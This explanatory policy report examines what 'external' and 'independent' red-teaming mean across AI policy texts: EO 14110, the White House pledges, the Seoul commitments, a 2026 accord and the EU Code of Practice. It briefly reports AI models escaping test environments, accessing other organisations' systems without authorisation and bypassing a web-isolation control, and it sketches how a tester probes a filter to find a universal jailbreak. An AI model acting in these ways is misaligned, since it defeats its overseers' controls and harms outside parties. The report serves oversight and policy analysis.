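# What counts as external or independent red-teaming in AI policy instruments

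## What makes a tester external, and six questions to ask of any arrangement

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. AI developers adopted the practice from computer security, where testers imitate the attackers an organisation might face. They use it to learn, for example, whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon or write malicious code, and how much effort that takes. A developer can run such tests with its own staff, but it also wants to sell the model, so governments and companies have increasingly turned to outsiders. Company pledges, American state laws and the European Union's rules for large models all now provide for some kind of outside testing or review. These texts describe the outsiders as "external", "independent" or "third-party", and the meaning of each word varies from text to text.

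### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

Evaluation is the broadest of the terms in use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply it to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Setting a model 500 chemistry exam questions and trying to trick it into giving a recipe for nerve gas are both evaluations, but only the second is red-teaming. Spring and Bawa also treat red-teaming as one component of safety and security evaluation in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

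An audit compares an organisation with a standard. Brundage and colleagues define it as a qualified person examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An auditor can often do this with documents and interviews. If a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, for example, the auditor might check the test records and their dates, talk to the staff who ran the tests, and report that the developer kept its promise. That report could be true even if nobody outside the company had tried to break the model.

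Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits by independent third parties from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Unless such a requirement also specifies adversarial testing, an audit may be able to satisfy it without including any.

Brundage and colleagues recommend putting adversarial testing at the core of any audit that covers misuse or security. Their model is penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission. These testers search for failures that nobody thought to list and combine small weaknesses, and a static checklist would miss both kinds of problem. An exercise can still meet their general definition of an audit without adversarial testing.

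### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The most influential American definition of AI red-teaming comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order. Section 3(d) of the official text on govinfo defined it as a structured effort to find an AI system's weak points, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The section added that dedicated red teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this work.

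The two uses of "often" made the definition broad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, pointed out that the concept was broader than red-teaming in computer security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. The definition also did not require testers to be independent of the developer. It treated collaboration between them as normal, and testing by a company's own employees could fully meet it.

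The reporting duty in section 4.2, like the definition, did not require an outside tester. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, developers of the most powerful models had to report the results of relevant tests that "the company has conducted". A year later, the White House fact sheet *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) recorded that companies had notified the Department of Commerce about the results of "their red-team safety tests".

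Although the order is no longer in force, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, keeps part of the order's definition in its online glossary under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. The entry includes the words about collaboration with developers but not the sentence about adversarial methods.

### Staff, contractors and outsiders with no tie

A model's testers may be the developer's own employees, contractors the developer pays, or people with neither a job nor a contract with the company. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, calls testing by these groups first-party, second-party and third-party evaluation, respectively, and places the three on a spectrum of independence.

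Auditors have long used the same labels differently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes their convention, in which a second party is a customer or other contractual counterparty, or someone the counterparty hires, and a third party is an ostensibly independent body that takes on the audit as a specific job. A firm that a developer hires to attack its model is therefore a second party in *FLARE-AI*'s terms and a third party in an auditor's. *Outsider Oversight* reserves "external" for people with no direct employment or contractual tie to the organisation under review, so it would class the hired firm as a third party but not as external.

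Policy texts and company announcements often count anyone outside the developer's staff as external. This loose definition is the practical one to adopt, provided the reader remembers that it leaves open who chose the tester and who paid. "Independent" should be reserved for external testers whose choice of methods, findings and income do not depend on the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar minimum: full editorial control, open handling of conflicts of interest, no significant commercial ties and no payment that depends on the result.

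Many outside reviews have fallen short of that. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, mostly from American regulation, covering areas from organic food to nursing homes. In six of the ten third-party schemes, the audited organisation both selected and paid the auditor. They concluded that if the organisation also decides the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little follow-up is required, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit".

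Their AI examples come from hiring software. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and routed any public communication of the results through its own public relations channels. Anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors reviewed documentation for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Pymetrics, another hiring company, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask.

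*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the finding that many assessments described as external were in fact hybrids: the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope of the assessment and perhaps could veto the release of unfavourable findings. Raji and colleagues did not count AI audits, so the "many" is based on a few cases and on the pattern in other industries. But arrangements at the leading AI companies were not very different at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically worked under confidential, one-off contracts and depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

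Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. The testers with the fewest conflicts of interest therefore tend to see the least. Invited testers see more, but Kalkar and colleagues observe that the company controls the terms whether it opts in to a test or commissions and pays for one.

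### Six questions

The terms of an arrangement are more informative than its label. Six questions bring them out:

1. Who selects the testers?
2. Who pays them, and what other ties do they have to the developer?
3. What access do they get to the model and to information about it?
4. How much time do they have?
5. Who sets the scope?
6. Who controls publication?

Raji and colleagues collect good evidence from other industries on selection and payment. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones. Other ties can also weaken audits. Auditors do lower-quality work for clients who may buy other services from them later, and in an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected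 before.

How far this applies to red-teaming is uncertain. A successful attack on a model is fairly clear-cut, so a tester would find it difficult to soften the result the way an inspector can soften a judgement about cleanliness. But a tester who wants next year's contract can try less hard, and a report of failed attacks may give the reader little idea of how hard the testers tried.

Access, time and scope determine how closely a test resembles a real attack. The test should simulate an adaptive attacker, someone who studies a particular defence and keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out. A tester who can only run a fixed list of attacks, or who has to stop after a few days, does not simulate such an attacker.

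Scope covers which harms the testers look for, which version of the model they test, whether they may follow up on unexpected findings, and whether the safeguards are on. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model can do, and testing with them on shows how well they work, so a good result on one test can't substitute for a good result on the other.

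A developer may withhold a tester's report or quote only its favourable parts. It may also have a redaction right, a contractual power to have material removed before the report is published. Withholding some material is reasonable, because a full description of a successful attack also gives attackers instructions. It therefore matters who decides which details are too dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues found that the documents companies publish with new models sometimes did not name the outside evaluators.

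### Three levels of access

Access is the most technical of the six questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a scale for it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). Each level specifies how far testers can see into the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have to test it.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), testers have black-box access. They can send requests and read the model's replies and reasoning text, but they cannot look inside the model. Unlike ordinary customers, they get a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and they can turn off the filters that screen messages. The developer also shares basic information, including the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards. Testing lasts at least 20 business days.

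AL2 adds grey-box access, a partial view of the internals. Testers can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), which may bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss. They can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its reply, which lets them estimate how often an answer would appear without repeating the request thousands of times. They also see how the filters respond to each message and get a detailed description of how the developer ran its own evaluations.

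AL3 gives testers white-box access. They can inspect and change the model's internal computations, retrain it towards objectives they define, and examine the filters directly. They also receive the developer's full internal test reports and have more than 20 business days to test.

The case for deeper access is that black-box testing can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues note that it has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. The main objection to deeper access is the risk of leaks, since a tester's notes on how to bypass a filter would be useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements can contain this risk, and that companies could already offer AL2.

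Practice was well behind that when Charnock and colleagues wrote. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, which is too short for AL1. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, and of no company that had allowed more than 20 business days, the figure in the EU's Code of Practice. Their levels are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) of Brundage and colleagues, which grade how much confidence an audit can support.

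### Two external firms, one model

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, test a model that a developer is about to release. Neither firm belongs to the developer, so both are external.

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks it from three bidders | A government agency assigns it from a register |
| Payment and ties | The developer pays its fee and buys other consulting from it | A fund with contributions from all developers pays it; it sells them nothing else |
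| Access | The same interface as customers, safeguards on | AL2 |
| Time | 5 business days | 30 business days |
| Scope | 300 harmful requests that the developer wrote | Any attack, with freedom to change plan |
| Publication | The developer may edit the report or withhold it | Birch publishes; only the agency may remove dangerous detail |

Alder sends its 300 requests and the model refuses every one. If those requests were a random sample from some larger pool, Alder could say with 95 percent confidence that the model complies with fewer than 1 in 100 requests from that pool. A model that complied with 1 in 100 would refuse all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05).

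Birch meets the same refusals in its first week. It then learns from the filter's responses which wordings set it off, and on day 17 it finds a universal jailbreak, a way of disguising requests that works across most harmful topics. Alder's figure is still correct, because no request in its pool used the disguise. The developer could truthfully announce of either firm that external experts had red-teamed the model before release.

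Real arrangements often mix answers from the two columns, and a weak answer to one question can cancel the benefit of a strong answer to another. Raji and colleagues suggest, for example, that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent. If Birch had worked under Alder's publication terms, the developer would still have learned of the jailbreak and could have fixed it, but customers and regulators might never have heard about it.

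## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

Leading AI companies made their first major pledge of outside testing to the White House in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The first was "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Outside testing also appears in two later voluntary texts, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The word "independent" appears undefined in all three texts.

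### The 2023 commitments

Companies that signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) agreed to develop a red-teaming programme that included "drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases" of the models the text covered. The programme had to give significant attention to risks from biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that control tools or physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as discrimination. Companies also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and the results of adversarial testing.

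That partly settles the questions of scope and publication. The text contains nothing on who selects the experts, who pays them, what access they get or how long they have. A biologist whom the developer invited and paid to spend one afternoon with a model could count as an independent domain expert. The developer also writes the published report and may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it thinks would be irresponsible to disclose.

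The July commitments applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company could therefore release a new model somewhat weaker than GPT-4 without having to red-team it under the commitments. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced the industry's best model with the best model "produced by the company making the commitment". This brought in companies that trailed the leaders, but it may also have opened a gap, because the July text compared new models with released ones, whereas the September text refers to models a company has "produced". Read literally, the September text would exempt a new release if the company already had a stronger unreleased model.

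The September version also added qualifications. Companies had to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new phrase made red-teaming subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations.

### What companies disclosed about their red-teaming

Neither version set up a way to check compliance. The most thorough attempt to check it came from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company met 53 percent of the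 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

Three of the indicators concerned red-teaming, and on those the average was only 35 percent.

| Red-teaming indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 of 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | 8 of 16: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
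| Coverage of all the listed risks | 2 of 16: Anthropic, OpenAI |

Six companies (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce) met none of the three. Only five of the 16 earned the point for reporting adversarial testing results, which the sixth commitment required.

The external indicator was easy to meet. Wang and colleagues required evidence of an organised effort, so Adobe's bug bounty, a standing offer of rewards to people who report flaws, did not qualify. Anthropic received a point for working with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in a red-teaming challenge. Wang and colleagues did not ask who had paid the testers, how long they had worked or whether they could publish. The eight companies that received a point had used outside testers, but some or all of those testers may have been far from independent.

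A missing point is harder to interpret. It means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have used outside testers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the sixth commitment. But the first commitment also includes a promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures", so a company that released a model within scope without disclosing its outside testers had broken that part of the pledge.

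The scoring is also inconsistent about Amazon, which got no point for external red-teaming because the researchers found no relevant evidence. In their note on another indicator, however, they record that Amazon had reported using external red-teaming but had not given the results, so the true count may be nine.

Even a perfect count would not show whether the pledge caused any of this testing. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent across all the indicators, and the September group averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the commitments. They recommend that future pledges define fulfilment and require companies to report publicly on what they did. They also note that the 2023 text did not indicate how much red-teaming was wanted.

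### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments also covered developers from outside the United States, including Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies affirmed their commitment to current best practice, including internal and external red-teaming, and said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.

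*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by ETO AGORA, is more specific about outsiders in its passage on risk assessment. It says companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Its examples of external evaluators are independent third parties, the companies' home governments, and other bodies that those governments think suitable.

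The 2026 wording is weaker than the 2023 wording on outside experts. It requires a company to consider outside results, which the company can do without commissioning any tests. The phrase "as appropriate" lets the company judge when those results matter, and independent evaluators are only an example of a possible source. A company could comply by considering only its own government's findings.

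The Seoul text improves on the 2023 text in other ways. The 2023 promise to use outside experts was tied to public releases, while the Seoul risk assessments run across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also cover whether a company's safeguards work, which the 2023 text did not single out. Government bodies appear as possible evaluators for the first time.

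### The Accord's four commitments

The Accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI in general.

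Six executives signed the document alongside President Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier texts, are not among the signatories. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, holds the text, and the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

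1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers intend), during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working and that the company fixes any problems.
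3. A partnership with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who checks for itself whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

The 2026 wording no longer mentions red-teaming. The third commitment lets companies choose between an auditor and an evaluator, who might do very different work. A company could keep the commitment by hiring a firm to inspect its logs and interview its staff, or by hiring specialists to attack its filters for a month.

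The phrase "operating as intended" also makes the developer's intentions the standard. If a developer designs a filter to block 90 percent of requests for help with malware, and an auditor confirms that it does, the filter is operating as intended. Yet an attacker who tries ten wordings of a request, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success, would get through at least once about 65 percent of the time (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 10). An attacker who adapts to each refusal should do better.

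For the incidents that led to the Accord, though, this is worth checking. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. That control was clearly not working as intended, and a competent outside assessor might have found the weakness first. The incidents also happened during testing, which the 2023 promise to use independent experts for public releases did not cover.

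The three texts give these answers to the six questions:

| Question | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Not stated | Not stated for private evaluators; governments may suggest other bodies | The company finds its own partner |
| Payment and ties | "Independent", undefined | "Independent", undefined | "Independent", undefined |
| Access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
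| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scope | A list of risks | Risks across the model's life, including whether safeguards work | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Publication | The company reports results, with room to withhold dangerous detail | A general aim of transparency | Reports go to a board committee |

The Accord is weaker on publication than the 2023 pledges. Its signatories say that its four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but none of the layers provides for publishing an assessor's report.

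### The December deadlines

The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines after a meeting between the six companies and its AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. Its statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

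Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet every deadline announced so far and still have no findings a year later.

The order of the dates is also odd. The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for those auditors to check against. This could be useful if an auditor pushed for stricter standards in January, but a company and its newly hired auditor could also decide together what the auditor will check.

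The wording has also changed, from the Accord's "independent external auditor or evaluator" to a statement that companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The shorter version may just be shorthand, and it does not replace the Accord. But "hire" makes it explicit that the company chooses the auditor and, presumably, pays them. Raji and colleagues found that this arrangement is common in audits outside AI.

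### The dispute over a voluntary start

Avani Desai raised the main objection in an opinion piece five weeks after the signing. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Her example is a firm that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it had helped design. Customers might take such a report as an endorsement of the whole system.

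Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because she is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Readers can check her objection against the third commitment, where the definitions are missing. Her interest matters more for the remedies she proposes, which include minimum qualifications for assessors, independent quality review and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Such rules would favour established assurance firms over small groups of researchers who are good at breaking models. She concedes that assurance professionals and technical evaluators bring different skills, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Her other proposals, such as disclosing commercial ties before work starts and stating what an assessment left out, would not obviously favour her firm.

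The administration argues that companies can act now and should answer for their own products. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president also spoke in favour of working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

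Among the signatories, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to trust that the technology works as intended, and presented the layers of auditing and controls as a way to build that trust, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how a company earns trust. Amodei was more cautious and told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". To explain how they are meeting the third commitment, Anthropic has since pointed to outside evaluators with employee-like access, and OpenAI has pointed to pilots of embedded assessment.

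Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, and nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer. A detailed legal definition written in September 2026 might have locked in a poor method. But others can learn from these experiments only if the results are made public, and the Accord has no reporting requirement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies that auditors are supposed to check may write the missing definition of independence themselves.

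The White House described the 2023 pledge as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws would be needed. The Accord's signatories say only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

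## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can handle many different tasks. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale across the EU.

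Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, provides for it to be done "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which presents the two as alternatives. Recitals help courts and regulators interpret a law but do not create duties. On the Act's wording alone, a company could meet the duty using only its own staff.

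The expectation that outsiders will take part comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that the Commission released in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led three of the working groups behind the Code, drafted its Safety and Security chapter. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, although the drafters warn that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

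Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they release a model in the EU. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 3.4 sets out what model evaluators need, and Appendix 3.5 requires some of them to be external.

### Who counts as a qualified independent evaluator

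Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to their own teams. To qualify, evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk in question, experience evaluating models, and information security procedures, and must have agreed to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of suitable experience, such as holding a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or having worked in the field for three years.

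Unlike the White House and Seoul texts, the Code's glossary defines "independent external". The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, and must be free from its control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations". Contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom. The definition is less clear about the evaluator's methods than about its income and findings, because a developer could decide which questions the evaluator asks without controlling its conclusions.

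The Code also doesn't make clear when a fee becomes financial dependence. The developer selects the evaluator and will usually pay it, which the Code neither forbids nor limits. A firm that earns 5 percent of its income from one developer is probably independent, and one that earns 80 percent probably isn't, but the glossary sets no threshold between them.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is developing a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. In July 2026, it presented a draft to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, records that participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its position as provisional.

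The Code lists red-teaming as one evaluation method among several, alongside question sets, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, so even a fully independent evaluation might not include it. Other clauses also require adversarial work. Evaluations must include open-ended testing and must draw out a model's capabilities as skilfully as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario could. If the developer's case for release depends on particular safeguards, the evaluations must also test those safeguards against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The Code does not make clear whether outside evaluators must do all this themselves or may divide it with the developer's staff.

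### Access, time and other resources

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of access and resources as internal teams. Appendix 3.4 lists specific items, which correspond to all three of the access levels from black-box (AL1) to white-box (AL3):

| What the Code mentions | Closest access level |
|---|---|
| A version of the model with the fewest safeguards | AL1 |
| The model's reasoning text and standing instructions | AL1 |
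| Logits, the raw scores behind the model's choice of words | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning | AL2 |
| Results of past evaluations | AL2 or AL3, depending on the detail |
| Activations and gradients, which show the model's internal computations and how changes to them would affect its output | AL3 |

The Code requires "adequate access", and the more revealing items only "as appropriate". A developer could therefore offer AL1 and argue that it is adequate for the risk at hand. The Code also doesn't explicitly list how the filters respond to each message, which AL2 testers can see and which would be valuable to anyone testing safeguards. It mentions only "other technical details", which may or may not include this.

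The Code is similarly flexible on time. Evaluators must have long enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what suits most risks and methods. The example serves as a benchmark, so a developer that allowed ten days would need to explain why that was enough. Twenty business days is still much longer than the one week that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

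The Code of Practice assumes a much more persistent adversary when it addresses model theft. Its standard threat from outside criminals is equivalent to ten experienced security professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working for three months put in about 600 working days, while three evaluators with 20 days each put in 60. This suggests that four weeks may be a short time for an evaluation, but the comparison is rough, since evaluators start with access that a thief lacks and the Code uses the ten-person threat only to set security goals for protecting the model.

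Evaluators must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering help to find bugs that would make a model look less capable than it is. A signatory may rely on an outside evaluator's statement that the evaluator has adequate staff. The signatory must not store or analyse the evaluator's prompts and the model's replies without express permission. This rule matters for independence because a developer that could read the tests as they came in could patch the model against those particular attacks.

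Providers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that safety depends on these judgements, which providers make by their own criteria and do not have to disclose as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code goes some way towards this by requiring signatories to keep records of key decisions for the AI Office, but they need to hand the records over only on request.

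### Two ways to skip the outside evaluation

The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It applies separately to each systemic risk. Suppose a developer called Cedar released a model, Cedar Large, in March after a full assessment with outside evaluators. In September it wants to release Cedar Small, a cheaper model, without outside evaluation for cyberattack risk. Cedar would go through four steps:

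1. It picks Cedar Large as its "safe reference model". The model qualifies because it has been through the full assessment, the AI Office has its report, Cedar knows it in detail and no reason has emerged to doubt its safety.
2. It checks whether Cedar Small opens up any materially different way for a cyberattack to happen, and finds none.
3. It runs lightweight, up-to-date benchmarks on both models. Cedar Small scores 44 out of 100 on hacking tasks and Cedar Large scores 52, so the new model passes. Cedar could also disregard a minor increase that did not materially raise the risk.
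4. It compares the design, behaviour and safeguards of the two models, and finds no difference that it would expect to raise the risk materially.

Cedar must explain this reasoning in its report to the AI Office. If Cedar Small turned out to be more persuasive than Cedar Large, Cedar would still need outside evaluators for harmful manipulation.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a weaker model, and a developer can't easily use it for a new model that is far ahead of its predecessors. But the benchmarks in step 3 measure abilities, so they would not reveal that Cedar Small has a cheaper filter that is easier to get past. Only step 4 could catch that, and it covers "known differences", which Cedar itself looks for.

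The choice of reference model can also weaken the exemption. Any model released before the Code came out meets the first condition, even if outsiders never tested it, although the developer must still know it well and have no reason to think it unsafe. Cedar Small could also become the reference for the next model once it had completed its own assessment. If each of five successive models scored one point higher than the last, and Cedar treated each increase as minor, the fifth would be five points above the last model that outsiders had tested. The Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty, which should limit this drift, but it does not require developers to compare new models with the one outsiders tested. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or treat the newer model as fully subject to the Code.

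The second exemption is for developers who can't find a suitable evaluator. Suppose Cedar now plans a more powerful model, Cedar Max, and the first exemption doesn't apply:

1. Cedar starts looking early and opens a public call for evaluators of biological risk for 20 business days, the Code's example of a suitable search.
2. Three firms reply. One earns most of its income from Cedar, one has no adequate security procedures, and the third is fully booked until February.
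3. Cedar promptly notifies the firms it has identified but can't appoint any of them in time.
4. It counts the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, for instance by requiring a larger safety margin.
5. It releases Cedar Max in December and justifies its use of the exemption in its report.

The clause does not require Cedar to wait for the third firm. It also sets no minimum fee, so a developer that offered poor terms might get no replies and then cite the lack of replies. The AI Office could challenge such a search as inadequate, but it would usually do so after the release. A strict independence standard also makes the second exemption easier to use, because fewer firms will meet it. Small companies that struggle to find an evaluator may ask the AI Office for help.

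### Outside researchers after release

Measure 3.5 covers testing after a model is on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, its reasoning text if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may provide access through an online interface, on the evaluator's or the company's equipment, or by letting anyone download the model. Models that are "similarly safe or safer" are also exempt from this measure.

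The company chooses the researchers, but it must publish suitable criteria for judging applications. It may set stricter criteria for access to the model version without safeguards than for the one that customers use. It may look at the researchers' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it needs their express permission to train models on their prompts or the model's replies.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators, such as by suing them or cancelling their accounts, for testing a model or publishing what they find. The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, break the law on confidential user data, use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published procedure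 for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure cannot let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except where a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This power to delay is much narrower than a general right to redact. But the protection seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so it may not protect a researcher who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary paid account without having applied.

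### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report explains why the developer chose its outside evaluators, how their input affected the decision to release, and what access and resources they received. The developer can instead have the evaluators give the AI Office the information about access and resources directly, which would let them mention anything they asked for and did not get.

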